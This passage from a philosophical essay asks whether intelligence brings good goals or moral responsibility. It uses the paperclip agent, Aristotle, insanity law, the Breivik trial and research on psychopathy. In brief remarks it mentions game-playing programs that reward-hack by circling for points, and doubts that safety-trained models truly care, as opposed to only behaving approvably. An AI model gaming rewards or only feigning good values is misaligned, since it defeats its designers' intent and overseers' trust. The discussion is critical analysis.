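Pearce also thought that a perfectly rational agent would not arbitrarily put a weaker preference ahead of a stronger one. The farmers' desire to live might well be stronger than any desire the agent has. But the agent can accept this without contradicting itself, because it ranks outcomes by the number of paperclips, not by the strength of anyone's preferences.

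### Could an agent reason its way to a better goal?

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tries to derive ethics from intelligence without claiming that knowledge alone motivates. He starts by asking what "maximize paperclips" means, such as whether it includes staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that can never hold paper because there is no paper left. Programmers could not answer all such questions in advance, so the agent would have to learn exactly what its final goal is.

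This looks impossible at first. An agent can learn an instrumental goal by checking whether it serves some further goal, but a final goal has no further goal behind it. Petersen suggests that an agent could instead fill in a vague goal by looking for the version that best fits everything else it believes and wants. Dickens's Scrooge seems to do something like this when he comes to value good company over money. Petersen then argues as follows:

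1. A coherent agent plans for its future selves to continue pursuing its goals.
2. Software can copy and alter itself, so there may be no sharp line between an agent's future self and its descendant. What lasts is a thread of connected goals.
3. The thread also runs backwards to the people who designed the agent, so to learn its own goal, the agent must consider what they wanted. They presumably wanted paperclips that people could use.
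4. The designers' goals have no sharp boundary with other people's, so the agent has to look for coherence among everyone's goals. This, Petersen says, plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

The third step is doubtful, because we can know why we have a desire without adopting the purpose it originally served. People want sex partly because their ancestors' desire for it led to children, but a couple who use contraception are not confused about what they want. The agent could likewise decide that staples don't count without asking what its designers would have preferred. The fourth step is doubtful too, because Caligula can take account of all his victims' goals and use what he learns to hurt them more.

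Petersen recognises some of these limits. He cites Gibbard's Caligula as a reason to doubt that coherence alone makes an agent ethical. He also concedes that his argument may not apply to a simple goal, such as making clips of one exact alloy, size and shape. He put the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30%.

### Are intelligent agents likely to have good goals?

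Petersen's 30% is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which is not a claim about how often intelligence and good goals go together. According to one reply to *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, the thesis is obviously true in principle but obviously false in practice, because some combinations of intelligence and goals are much easier for humans to build than others.

Highly intelligent people clearly don't always have good goals. Armstrong contrasts the humanitarian Charles Darwin with the vindictive Isaac Newton, and mentions Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare programme and had prisoners killed in its experiments. Armstrong chose these examples to show how much scientists vary, so they are not evidence of whether intelligent people are better or worse than others on average.

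In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that the thesis does not apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because they absorb human values along with knowledge from the text they learn from. He adds that any intelligence without such values could not tell which possibilities were relevant, and would have too many to consider. But values can direct an agent's attention without being good. If Caligula wanted to burn down a city, for example, that aim would lead him to notice which roofs were dry enough to burn.

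Human writing also contains plenty of cruelty, so learning from it need not make a system kind. However, Myers and Everett report growing evidence that more capable models now tend to match human moral intuitions more closely. They attribute this largely to deliberate safety training, and say that capable models without it do not match them as closely. They also doubt that the training makes models really care about people, rather than behave in ways people approve of.

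Dung thinks current methods support the thesis, because developers can train a system to become very good at earning almost any reward they specify. He mentions game-playing programs that go round in circles to collect points instead of playing as their designers intended. He leaves open whether a system could learn a wide range of real-world skills from just any reward.

To judge whether an agent probably has good goals, we need to know where its goals came from. A clever stranger probably cares about some of the things we care about, because he is human and grew up among people. We don't have that reason to trust a clever agent whose history is unlike ours.

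### Cleverness and practical wisdom

Aristotle drew a similar distinction in Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He wrote that cleverness is the ability to hit whatever target we set ourselves, and that we praise it if the target is good and call it villainy if the target is bad. Practical wisdom requires cleverness, but it also requires aiming at the right things. A poisoner who knows as much about doses as a good doctor, and is just as skilled at giving them, is clever but lacks practical wisdom because his aim is bad.

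Aristotle did not think the poisoner could become wise just by reasoning more. Practical reasoning starts from a view of what is best, and he thought only a good person has the correct view, because vice distorts it. A person who starts from a corrupt view and reasons well will get better at doing bad things. We become good largely through upbringing and habit.

Socrates held that virtue is a kind of knowledge and that nobody knowingly does wrong. Aristotle thought Socrates was half right, because full virtue requires practical wisdom but is not identical to it. He compared someone with good natural impulses but no wisdom to a strong man who cannot see and falls harder because of his strength.

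*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) applies a similar distinction to machines. It treats intelligence as pursuing a given goal and wisdom as questioning whether that goal is worth pursuing, so it proposes a separate "wisdom layer" for AI systems. Aristotle's account suggests that asking the question is not enough, because Caligula could ask whether burning villages is worth doing and decide that it is.

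What Aristotle calls cleverness is close to what Bostrom calls intelligence, but Aristotle thought the poisoner was mistaken about what is worth doing, not merely different from the doctor. It is less clear what he could say about the paperclip agent, because his view of what is best for us depends on what human beings are like.

### Does intelligence make wrongdoing worse?

At the start of the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant argues that only a good will is good without qualification. Intelligence, courage and self-control are valuable in many ways, but they can become extremely bad in someone whose will is not good. He says coolness makes a scoundrel far more dangerous and also directly more abominable in our eyes.

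A calm burglar is more dangerous than a nervous one because he makes fewer mistakes. Kant thinks that we would also find him more abominable, even if he stole no more. One explanation is that he thought about what he was doing, so we cannot blame the crime on panic or rage and suppose that he would have stopped if he had reflected. Coolness is not the same as intelligence, though, since people of any intelligence can stay calm or lose their temper.

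Intelligence can make an agent more to blame by helping it foresee the harm it will cause. Suppose two factory owners dump the same solvent in a river. One has no idea that a town downstream drinks the water. The other is a chemist who has worked out roughly how many people will fall ill. The chemist seems much more to blame, and criminal law makes similar distinctions. The Model Penal Code, an influential American draft from 1962, treats causing harm knowingly as more serious than causing it recklessly or negligently. But the chemist is more to blame because of what he knew, not because he was more intelligent. If the other owner had known the same, he would have been just as much to blame. If neither had known, we might still blame the chemist more, because he could easily have worked out the danger.

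An intelligent agent may also have more control over what happens, because it can think of other ways to get what it wants. A man who robs a shop because he sees no other way to feed his family has a partial excuse, which he would lack if he knew of food banks. Similarly, the paperclip agent's ruining the farmers is harder to excuse if it knows how to get the same metal from a barren planet.

Low intelligence can be a partial excuse. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the United States Supreme Court ruled that states may not execute people with intellectual disabilities. It reasoned that they are often less able to process information, learn from experience and control their impulses, and that these limitations reduce their culpability but do not exempt them from punishment.

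Blame does not necessarily keep rising with intelligence. If a professor and a bus driver each poison a spouse for the insurance money, and both know what they are doing, the professor's greater intelligence does not seem to make her crime worse. People may still say that she of all people should have known better. That complaint makes sense if her education taught her something about right and wrong that the bus driver never had a chance to learn. Otherwise, it may only reflect the common expectation that clever people are good.

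The paperclip agent foresees every death, has time to think and does not act in anger, so neither ignorance nor panic excuses it. But it may be unable to see those deaths as a reason to stop. Philosophers count the ability to recognise such reasons as part of *normative competence*, and many think an agent without that ability is not to blame, however intelligent it is.

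## Are abhorrent goals a sign of insanity?

An agent can plan brilliantly and still seem mad because of what it wants. Newspapers often call murderers mad, and the farmers might say the same of the paperclip agent. The word may be only an insult. Anyone who means it as a diagnosis must either find something wrong with the agent besides its goal or explain why the goal itself is an illness.

### Brutishness and moral insanity

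In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes vice from brutishness. A vicious person deliberately pursues bad things because he thinks they are good. A brutish person has desires that hardly any human being shares, like the female creature who was said to rip open pregnant women and eat the fetuses. Aristotle thinks some people have such desires by nature, while others get them from disease, madness or habit. His examples include a man who killed and ate his mother, and people who acquired strange desires through childhood abuse.

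Aristotle's category covers strange desires as well as cruel ones. He places nail-biting and eating earth outside ordinary vice, along with a man's fear of a weasel, which he blames on disease. By this standard, wanting to count blades of grass looks closer to madness than a swindler's greed does.

Aristotle calls brutishness more horrible than vice but less dangerous, because the brutish person lacks reason, while the bad man has it and misuses it. He estimates that a bad man would do ten thousand times as much harm as a brutish one. This account of brutishness fits someone who lives by his senses alone, but not Caligula, whose desires seem brutish even though he plans skillfully. Aristotle also notes that people use "brutish" as a term of abuse for extreme vice, and that may be the only sense in which it applies to Caligula.

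In 1835 James Prichard, a physician in Bristol, described patients who reasoned soundly but had diseased feelings. He called their condition "moral insanity", at a time when "moral" could refer to feelings and character in general. *The History of Psychiatry in Bristol* quotes his definition of it as a morbid perversion of the feelings "without any illusion or erroneous convictions impressed upon the understanding". Some of these patients were full of unprovoked anger and malice, and others were driven to steal. Prichard was challenging the English courts. In a passage quoted in *Bibliographical Notices*, he complained that they recognised no insanity without delusion.

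Prichard distinguished wickedness from madness. According to a review of his book, *A Treatise on Insanity, and Other Disorders Affecting the Mind*, he rejected the German professor Heinroth's theory that depravity is the essential cause of madness, since many pious and kindly people had gone mad. But his diagnosis of moral insanity doesn't explain a patient's malice if that malice is the doctor's only evidence of disease.

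Sometimes there is evidence of illness besides the goals themselves. In 2003 the American neurologists Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow described a 40-year-old schoolteacher who began collecting child pornography and made advances to his young stepdaughter. He had a large tumour at the front of his brain. The urges disappeared when surgeons removed it, came back when it regrew, and disappeared again after a second operation. This gives us good reason to call his desires a symptom, but we have no such reason for Caligula, who has no tumour and has always wanted the same things.

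### What courts mean by insanity

In 1843 Daniel M'Naghten shot the British prime minister's secretary because he believed the Tories were persecuting him. A jury acquitted him as insane, and the House of Lords then asked the judges to explain the law. They answered that a defendant is not guilty if a disease of the mind so damaged his reason that he did not know what he was doing or that it was wrong. *With Decision in Kahler, SCOTUS Upholds Narrowed Insanity Defense* explains that this test became the most influential version of the insanity defence.

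The legal test for insanity concerns what a defendant knows, so it does not excuse anyone for having a horrible goal. A man who cuts his neighbour's throat believing he is slicing a loaf meets the test because he does not know what he is doing. Caligula does not meet it when he burns a village, because he knows what he is doing and that people call it wrong.

Lawyers still dispute whether "wrong" here means illegal or immoral, and the judges' own answers gave some support to each reading. English courts chose "illegal" in the case of Windle (1952), who had killed his suicidal wife with aspirin and told the police he supposed they would hang him for it. He evidently knew he had broken the law, so he had no defence even if he thought he had done the right thing. New York's highest court had taken the other view in 1915. Judge Benjamin Cardozo imagined a loving mother who kills her child because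 of a delusion that God commanded it. She knows the law forbids killing, but Cardozo thought it would be a mockery to say that she knows her act is wrong.

Cardozo's reading does not excuse everyone who has an unusual morality. He said that an anarchist who thinks all government is wrong must still obey the law, and so must a believer whose cult demands human sacrifice. The mother differs from them because a disease has given her a false belief about what God told her.

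American states need not offer her this defence. In *Kahler v. Kansas* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court heard the appeal of a man sentenced to death for killing four members of his family. Kansas had dropped the test of whether a defendant could tell right from wrong. According to Oyez, a website about the Court's cases, the state still allowed mental illness as a defence if it prevented the defendant from having the state of mind the crime requires, such as an intention to kill. The Court ruled by six votes to three that the Constitution permits Kansas's approach.

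In his dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer compared two mentally ill killers and saw no moral difference between them. The first thinks his victim is a dog, while the second knows his victim is a person but thinks a dog has ordered him to kill her. Under the Kansas rule, only the first man can use his illness to avoid conviction, because the second intended to kill a person.

The philosopher Susan Wolf uses "sane" in a broader sense than these rules cover. Her sense includes the ability to recognise moral reasons, and it bears on whether psychopaths have an excuse.

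### The trial of Anders Breivik

On 22 July 2011, Anders Breivik killed eight people with a bomb in Oslo and then caused the deaths of 69 more on the island of Utøya, most of them at a political youth camp. He wanted to drive Muslims out of Europe and called the killings "cruel, but necessary". He admitted what he had done, so the main question at his trial was whether he was sane.

Norwegian law at the time exempted anyone who was psychotic during a crime from punishment, even if the psychosis had not caused the crime. Psychosis severely disturbs a person's grasp of reality, often through hallucinations or delusions. The prosecutors asked the court to commit Breivik to compulsory psychiatric care, while Breivik wanted to be found sane.

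Two pairs of court-appointed psychiatrists disagreed about Anders Behring Breivik. Torgeir Husby and Synne Sørheim reported in November 2011 that he was psychotic and had paranoid schizophrenia. They thought his central delusion was that he had to save everyone from doom, and that his rank in a nonexistent organisation called the Knights Templar made him responsible for deciding who should live and die. Agnar Aspaas and Terje Tørrissen reported in April 2012 that he was not psychotic. They found that he held extreme political views and had narcissistic and antisocial personality disorders.

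In its August 2012 judgment, *The 22 July case*, the Oslo District Court examined the evidence for schizophrenia symptom by symptom and usually found a more ordinary explanation.

| What Breivik said or did | Husby and Sørheim | The court |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed a calling to decide who lives and dies | Bizarre delusion of grandeur | A claim at the core of political and religious terrorism |
| Said he knew what the psychiatrists were thinking | Delusion | Perhaps the boast of a former salesman |
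| Used terms such as "justiciar knight" and "suicidal humanism" | Invented words, a sign of disordered thought | Understandable terms, several of which other people use |
| Stopped working in 2006, moved in with his mother and played computer games | Decline caused by illness | Possibly compulsive gaming, an odd personality and, later, secret preparations |
| Showed no remorse and little emotion | Emotions blunted by illness | Left open, because this symptom alone would not be enough |

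The court also doubted that a man with untreated and worsening schizophrenia could have written a compendium of nearly 2,000 pages, built a bomb and hidden his plans for years. In its closing summary, reprinted as *Verdict and Sentence in the Anders Breivik Trial* (2012), it noted that of all the health professionals who had assessed him, only Husby and Sørheim found psychosis, and that extreme violence is not a diagnostic criterion for it. The judges concluded beyond reasonable doubt that he had been sane, and sentenced him to 21 years of preventive detention, which courts can extend for as long as he remains dangerous.

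### Telling a delusion from an extreme belief

Before calling a false and harmful belief a delusion, psychiatrists also ask whether other people in the person's culture or subculture hold it. The diagnostic manual used at the trial requires one type of schizophrenic delusion to be both culturally inappropriate and completely impossible, such as a man's belief that he can control the weather. Breivik's talk of civil war and ethnic doom was common on the far right, and Husby and Sørheim had noticed that he had copied much of his material from websites. The court criticised them for ignoring this context in their diagnosis.

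The psychiatry paper *Extreme Overvalued Beliefs* uses the term in its title for rigid beliefs that other people share and that are not delusions, such as those of Breivik and the hijackers of 11 September 2001.

The number of people who share a belief matters because it helps us work out where the belief came from. If a man could have picked it up from his friends and a few websites, we don't need an illness to explain why he has it, even if the whole movement ignores the evidence. This helps less with someone who starts a new movement, and nobody else shared Breivik's belief that he held high rank in the Knights Templar.

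The court therefore also considered how Breivik responded when people challenged his claims. Psychiatrists testified that patients usually defend real delusions, often becoming angry or sullen. Breivik instead toned down his claims. He told the police in October 2011 that he had given a "glossy picture" of the Knights Templar and that it was still being set up. Aspaas and Tørrissen concluded that he had always known he was making it up.

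Bortolotti, Broome and Mameli (2013), in *Delusions and Responsibility for Action*, report that Ingrid Melle favours another explanation, that Breivik might have had schizophrenia all along, with milder symptoms by the second examination. They add that public anger at the thought of his avoiding prison probably influenced what happened. The court had some evidence against Melle's explanation. A psychiatrist who saw Breivik in prison in September 2011, before Husby and Sørheim had finished their report, found his views extreme but not psychotic, and he described himself to her as a foot soldier.

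Bortolotti and colleagues also question whether a delusion should settle the matter. They describe Bill, a man with schizophrenia who attacked his neighbour after hallucinating that the neighbour was making a noise and insulting him. The hallucination helps to explain the attack, but the neighbour would not have deserved it even if he really had been noisy. Similarly, if the Knights Templar had existed and Breivik had been their commander, he would still have had no right to shoot teenagers. The judges in M'Naghten's case reasoned in much the same way when they said that a man who kills because of a delusion that someone is trying to kill him should go free, but not one who kills in revenge for an imaginary insult.

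A delusion might still be a sign that the illness has impaired a person's decision-making more generally. Bortolotti and colleagues accept this, but want evidence of this impairment in each case. They conclude that delusions are neither necessary nor sufficient for criminal insanity.

Both sides at Breivik's trial argued about what he believed and how his mind worked. Nobody had to decide whether wanting a Europe without Muslims was itself a symptom. If it were, many people with jobs, friends and no other symptoms would also be mentally ill.

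### Would he stop with a gun to his head?

The psychiatrist Thomas Szasz argued from the 1960s onwards that mental illness is a myth. In his view, illnesses are disorders of the body, and we call people mentally ill when their behaviour troubles us. The economist Bryan Caplan restated this in terms of consumer choice. A woman may have no yacht because she can't afford one, which economists call a constraint, or because she doesn't want one, which they call a preference. In *The Economics of Szasz* (2006), Caplan argues that most mental illnesses are extreme preferences, and he extends this even to delusions and hallucinations.

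To tell the two apart, Caplan asks whether a person would act differently with a gun to his head. If an alcoholic would stop drinking, he was able to stop all along and preferred not to. If even the gun would make no difference, he very probably cannot do what we are asking. In a 2019 Econlib post, Caplan adds that a threat can work immediately. "I'm divorcing you unless you stop drinking right now" might work, but nobody can stop being diabetic on the spot. One reader doubted that such a threat would work on a depressed spouse either.

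The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness* on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He thinks Caplan's distinction between preferences and constraints fails even for physical illness. Someone in bed with flu could get up and go to work if threatened with a gun, so by Caplan's test he just has an unusually strong preference for lying down.

Caplan answered years later in *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness*, on his blog Bet On It. He said that flu is still an illness because it constrains people as well as changing their preferences. When he is sick, he can't lift as much weight. He also complained that Alexander had barely mentioned Caplan's evidence that people with many supposed mental illnesses respond to incentives.

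Alexander's next reply, *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych* (2020), used a better example, which Marginal Revolution's *Scott Alexander and others on mental illness* (2020) quotes. Alexander thinks he could stop himself coughing, however strong the urge, if someone held a gun to his head. By Caplan's test, that makes coughing a preference, though it is also a symptom of an infection.

Caplan could reply that the infection is the illness, not the coughing, and that psychiatrists often can't point to anything like an infection. That is a fair point about how little psychiatrists know about causes. But he would be abandoning the test, because we would then decide who is ill by looking for a cause, regardless of whether the person could hold back the symptom.

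The test also measures what someone can do briefly under an extreme threat. A man who can hold back a cough for a minute may be unable to do it all week, and an alcoholic has to refuse a drink every evening with no gun pointed at him. Some people would not give in even to the gun. A mother who would rather die than hurt her child is not ill, and it would be wrong to say she is unable to hurt him. Caplan says that failing the test makes inability only very probable, which allows for exceptions, but those exceptions include the people with the strongest values, including fanatics.

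Delusions are harder to test, because a threat may change what a person says without changing what he believes. Similarly, when Breivik moderated his claims, the judges took this as evidence that he had no delusion, but a deluded man with enough self-control might also tell psychiatrists what he thinks they want to hear.

The two men later argued about how psychiatrists decide what to call a disorder. Alexander had written that an apolitical classification of mental disorders would be somewhere between undesirable and impossible. Caplan asked whether this meant that Alexander now agreed with him that mental illnesses are voluntary preferences, some of which society stigmatises. Alexander denied this in *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness*. His positions are consistent, just as plants can count as weeds because of what gardeners want and still be real plants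 that a gardener may be unable to get rid of.

Politics has affected the classification of mental disorders. The American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a disorder until 1973, although many gay people were content with their desires and troubled only by how others treated them. Under its current manual, a conflict between a person and society is not a disorder unless it results from a dysfunction in the person.

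### Can someone's values be mad?

Caplan thinks that calling someone's values mad expresses disapproval rather than describing an illness. He says that we are our real preferences, and that we may have plenty of room for improvement without being sick. Breivik put down his rifle when armed police reached him, so he was evidently able to stop. Caligula would presumably also stop burning the village if enough archers were aiming at him. Caplan can still call both men evil, and on his view neither has an excuse.

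Alexander's argument shows that an illness can work by changing what people want, but not that every horrible desire is an illness. People with a cough usually want to be rid of it, and many alcoholics want to be rid of their craving. A reader of a post by Caplan (2018) suggested calling a condition an illness when unconscious processes limit what the conscious mind is trying to do. By that standard, an alcoholic struggling to stay sober may be ill, but Caligula is not, because he approves of his cruelty and nothing in him resists it.

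But approving of one's desires does not prove that one is healthy. A woman in a manic episode may be delighted with her plan to give her house to a stranger. Her doctors have other grounds for thinking her ill. She has hardly slept for a week, she never wanted anything like this before, and after her last episode she was horrified by what she had done. The schoolteacher's tumour was the same kind of evidence, since it showed that something had gone wrong in him apart from his desires.

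The paperclip agent, by contrast, has no delusions, has not changed, and would not be grateful afterwards to anyone who made it care about wheat. The farmers may still want to change its goal, but they would be doing it for their own sake and could not claim to be curing it.

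## Is an agent to blame if it cannot grasp or feel moral reasons?

The farmers can be sure that the paperclip agent acts wrongly and still wonder whether it makes sense to blame it. They may curse hail that flattens their wheat, but they do not resent it as they would resent a neighbour who burned the wheat out of spite. The agent plans what it does, like the neighbour, but it has no more spite than the hail.

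### Resentment and the objective attitude

In his essay *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson described two ways of regarding other people. In the first, we have "reactive attitudes" towards them, such as resentment, gratitude and indignation. Mason explains in *Attitudes, Reactive* (2013) that these attitudes respond to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show one another. In her example, a passenger on a crowded bus steps on your toe. It hurts just as much if he lost his balance, but you will stop resenting him once you realise this.

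The second way is to see a person as someone to manage, treat, train or avoid, which Strawson called the objective attitude. We can still fear or pity him, but we do not resent him. Strawson wrote that "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him". Course material from the Open University distinguishes people who were only temporarily not responsible from those we excuse because of who or how they are, such as a child or an addict. Strawson thought the objective attitude appropriate for the latter. Notes from MIT OpenCourseWare point out that we can also switch between the two attitudes. A nurse may spend all morning managing a confused patient and still feel hurt by something he says at lunch.

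According to the same notes, we don't resent small children or people with serious mental illness because we don't think their actions show a lack of good will. That explains why the nurse forgives a delirious patient who hits her because he thinks she is a burglar, but not why we should excuse a mugger who knows how frightened his victim is. Strawson also connected resentment with a demand that others show us good will, and it seems pointless, and perhaps unfair, to demand something of a person who cannot understand the demand. This second reason also excuses the delirious patient, but it is the only one that excuses someone who knowingly hurts people and cannot see why he shouldn't.

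### Wolf's JoJo

Wolf's *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* (1987) describes such a person. JoJo is the favourite son of Jo the First, the sadistic dictator of a small country. The boy follows his father around, admires him and comes to share his values. As an adult, he has people jailed, tortured or killed whenever he feels like it. Nobody forces him to, and when he asks himself whether he wants to be this kind of person, he wholeheartedly says yes.

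Several philosophers, including Harry Frankfurt and Gary Watson in his early work, had tied responsibility to acting on desires or values that one endorses. Their view explains why we might excuse an addict who hates his own craving. But JoJo endorses his cruelty completely, so their view implies that he is responsible for it, and Wolf thinks he is not.

One might say that JoJo is not responsible because he didn't choose the values he grew up with. Wolf does not rely on this, because nobody else did either. To choose all our values, we would already need some values to choose by, so if responsibility required us to have created ourselves, nobody would be responsible for anything. She proposes that a responsible agent has to meet two conditions:

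1. The agent acts on values that she endorses.
2. The agent is sane, meaning that she knows what she is doing and can tell whether it is right or wrong.

A sane person did not create herself, but she can notice that something is wrong with her values and try to correct it. JoJo can't, because his upbringing has left him unable to see what is wrong with cruelty. The second condition resembles the legal tests for insanity but requires more than knowing what other people condemn. JoJo lacks normative competence because, although he knows that his victims' families call him a murderer, he cannot see that they have a point.

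Wolf's condition is about what an agent *can* see. A swindler from a kind family may never think about the pensioners she has ruined, but she is able to, so Wolf can blame her.

A common objection is that this condition excuses the worst people. Under it, a tyrant who occasionally feels shame and suppresses it is to blame, but one who can no longer feel shame is not. Wolf can reply that some people are responsible for having lost the ability. Aristotle compared such people to a man who has thrown a stone and cannot call it back, though he could have chosen not to throw it. Someone who silenced his own conscience over many years is responsible in this way, whereas JoJo was a child when his father corrupted him.

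She can also say that few wrongdoers are unable to see that they are acting wrongly. Wolf suggested that slave owners and Nazis might have a partial excuse if their societies made their mistakes unavoidable. Moody-Adams has argued that people in such societies usually could have questioned what they were doing and chose not to. If she is right, Wolf's condition excuses fewer people than it first seems to. But it still excuses JoJo, and some readers will think it should not.

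Wolf relied on what she took to be our untutored reaction to JoJo's case. Faraci and Shoemaker (2010) tested this reaction in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* and report that their data do not seem to support her. This weakens the example as evidence, but it does less damage to her argument about correcting one's own values, which does not depend on how many people would excuse JoJo.

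Wolf's condition also assumes that there are moral reasons for JoJo to recognise. Street would say that a perfectly coherent JoJo overlooks nothing and just has different values from ours. We would then have to define normative competence as the ability to recognise the reasons *we* accept, and JoJo could call us incompetent by his own standard.

### What do psychopaths know about right and wrong?

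Psychopaths are the real people who seem most like JoJo. Sinnott-Armstrong writes in *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* that they are few but commit a large share of serious crimes. Psychologists usually identify them with Robert Hare's checklist, which includes superficial charm, pathological lying, manipulativeness and impulsivity. An examiner scores each of its 20 items 0, 1 or 2, so psychopathy is a matter of degree.

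Many studies of what psychopaths understand use a test devised by the psychologist Elliot Turiel. He asked children about moral offences, such as hitting someone, and breaches of convention, such as wearing pyjamas to school. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* reports that most children treat the two differently by age four. They say that hitting would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, but wearing pyjamas would not.

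In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave a version of this test to 10 psychopaths and 10 other offenders, all charged with murder or manslaughter. The other offenders answered much as most adults do, but the psychopaths treated both types of offence alike. Blair's explanation was that psychopaths do not feel distress at other people's suffering, so they never learn that harming someone is a special kind of wrong.

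The psychopaths said that breaking any of the rules would be wrong, even if the teacher allowed it. This is odd, because if they thought hitting was wrong only because a rule forbids it, they should have said it was fine with the teacher's permission. Blair suspected that they were trying to look reformed in the hope of early release.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, changed the test to make this strategy useless. They gave 109 prisoners 16 scenarios, told them that half of the acts would be wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asked them to pick out that half. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did, but some individual components of psychopathy did, and so did IQ. They concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

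Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, objects that the new test required prisoners to predict which acts most people would consider wrong whatever the rules said, which an anthropologist can do for a society whose morality she does not share. Telling the prisoners that exactly half of the acts fit that description also made the test easier. Levy notes that intelligence explained 54% of the variation in scores, as one would expect if clever prisoners had worked out how others use moral words. He adds that prisoners with more of the emotional traits of psychopathy did worse.

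Results from other tests are also mixed. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Some studies used dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a bridge to stop a train that will kill five people. Others measured how people reason about moral problems. The average correlation between psychopathy and atypical answers was 0.14, so psychopathy accounted for about 2% of the variation. The correlation was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones. This suggests that even 0.14 may be too high, although the difference was not statistically significant.

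These numbers are also hard to interpret because the researchers counted willingness to push the man as a sign of abnormal judgement, and a utilitarian philosopher might push him too. Marshall and colleagues combined studies of what people consider relevant to morality and found a correlation of −0.26 between psychopathy and concern about harm. So psychopaths give only somewhat less weight to harm.

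Tests that focus on victims' feelings tend to show clearer differences. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found that psychopaths were more willing than other offenders to call accidental harm permissible, and suggested that psychopaths fail to appreciate what the victim goes through. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that the usual dilemmas test abstract principles and so miss how people judge causing distress. That study used separate questions for emotional distress and physical harm, and psychopathic traits did affect the answers.

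It also matters whose opinion researchers ask about. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an online study in which some Americans said whether they found an act acceptable, and others said whether society would. The results suggest that people with more psychopathic traits differ both in their own standards and in what they think society's are. The participants were not prisoners, and most would not count as psychopaths, so we may learn little from them about people with very high psychopathy scores.

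Most psychopaths can say which acts are wrong. A 2013 review of studies using six kinds of test, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concluded that any deficits psychopaths have in moral judgement "seem subtle". The studies cannot show whether psychopaths understand *why* an act is wrong as well as other people do, because a person can give the right answer about a stabbing without caring about the victim.

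### Do psychopaths refute moral rationalism?

Shaun Nichols thought that psychopaths are a problem for moral rationalism. He set out his case in *How Psychopaths Threaten Moral Rationalism* (2002). One of the claims he attacked is about psychology, namely that our ability to make moral judgements comes from our ability to reason. His argument against it runs roughly as follows:

1. If moral judgement comes from reason, people whose moral judgement is defective should also have some defect in their reasoning.
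2. Psychopaths' moral judgement is defective, as Blair's experiment seemed to show.
3. Their reasoning has no defect that would explain this. They are of normal intelligence and can work out what other people are thinking.
4. They do respond abnormally to other people's distress. So moral judgement probably depends on emotion.

Nichols supported the third step by pointing out that autistic children, who often find it hard to work out what others are thinking, still pass Turiel's test.

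He also attacked moral internalism, which ties sincere moral judgement to motivation. He asked students about a psychopath who says he knows that hurting people is wrong but doesn't care. Most said that he really understands that it is wrong. If so, the ordinary idea of a moral judgement does not include being moved by it.

In *Moral unreason*, Maibom (2005) denies the third step. She argues that psychopaths' practical reasoning is impaired, so rationalists can explain their immorality just as well as those who trace it to a lack of feeling. There is plenty of evidence that many psychopaths plan badly. Levy mentions a prisoner whose career plans included surgery, architecture, cooking and flying planes, though he was qualified for none of them. In an experiment by Joseph Newman and colleagues, prisoners played a card game they could stop at any time. They won money at first and then lost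 it more and more often, and psychopaths tended to keep playing for too long.

But this only partly explains how psychopaths treat other people. Many impulsive people who cannot manage their money are kind. Some psychopaths, as Levy notes, carry out long and careful plans, and nobody thinks they are nicer than those who end up in prison. Zavaliy's *On Rational Amoralists* (2012) argues more generally that calling such people irrational is either factually false or relies on a questionable idea of irrationality.

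Coates (2017), in *Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy*, prefers a different reply. He accepts that what psychopaths lack is feeling, but argues that we need feelings to respond to reasons at all. He draws on the neurologist Antonio Damasio's studies of patients with damage to the front of the brain. Their intelligence seemed normal, but they had lost the usual emotional reactions and made disastrous decisions about money and work. If feelings help us to respond to reasons of every kind, a lack of feeling can be a defect of reason too. This reply is more plausible than the claim that all psychopaths plan badly, but it does not explain why someone who feels enough to look after himself well should also have to feel for others.

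The second step of Nichols's argument has weakened since he wrote. If Aharoni and his colleagues are right, we do not know that psychopaths' moral judgement is defective, so there is no established defect to explain. Psychopaths would then be more useful for Nichols's other argument, as real people who judge that an act is wrong but are not motivated to avoid it.

Neither argument refutes moral rationalism in the sense used in the farmers' puzzle, the view that anyone who acts wrongly has a reason not to. Parfit could say that the mugger has such a reason but does not respond to it, just as a man can ignore a reason to see a doctor. In *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?*, Kennett (2006) likewise concludes that rationalist accounts of moral judgement fit the evidence. Psychopaths pose a greater problem for Smith's early view, because he expected all fully rational agents to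 want the same things. Zarpentine uses psychopaths to argue against that view, and suggests that we may have to give up moral rationalism to save morality. Foot had made a similar choice when she called an act wrong without claiming that the wrongdoer had a reason to stop.

### The case for excusing

Philosophers who agree about what psychopaths can and cannot do still disagree about whether they are to blame. According to *Responsibility status of the psychopath*, some think that a general ability to reason about what to do is enough for moral responsibility, while others also require an ability to grasp moral reasons.

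Levy belongs to the second camp, but in a 2013 paper he argues that psychopaths deserve less blame even if they have some moral knowledge. He thinks blame should depend partly on what an agent intends and which considerations the agent ignores. An ordinary mugger knows that his victim's terror is a serious reason to stop, and he ignores it. A psychopathic mugger may know that his victim is terrified and that people disapprove of what he is doing, but he does not see the terror as a serious reason to stop. Levy therefore thinks the psychopath's act expresses less ill will.

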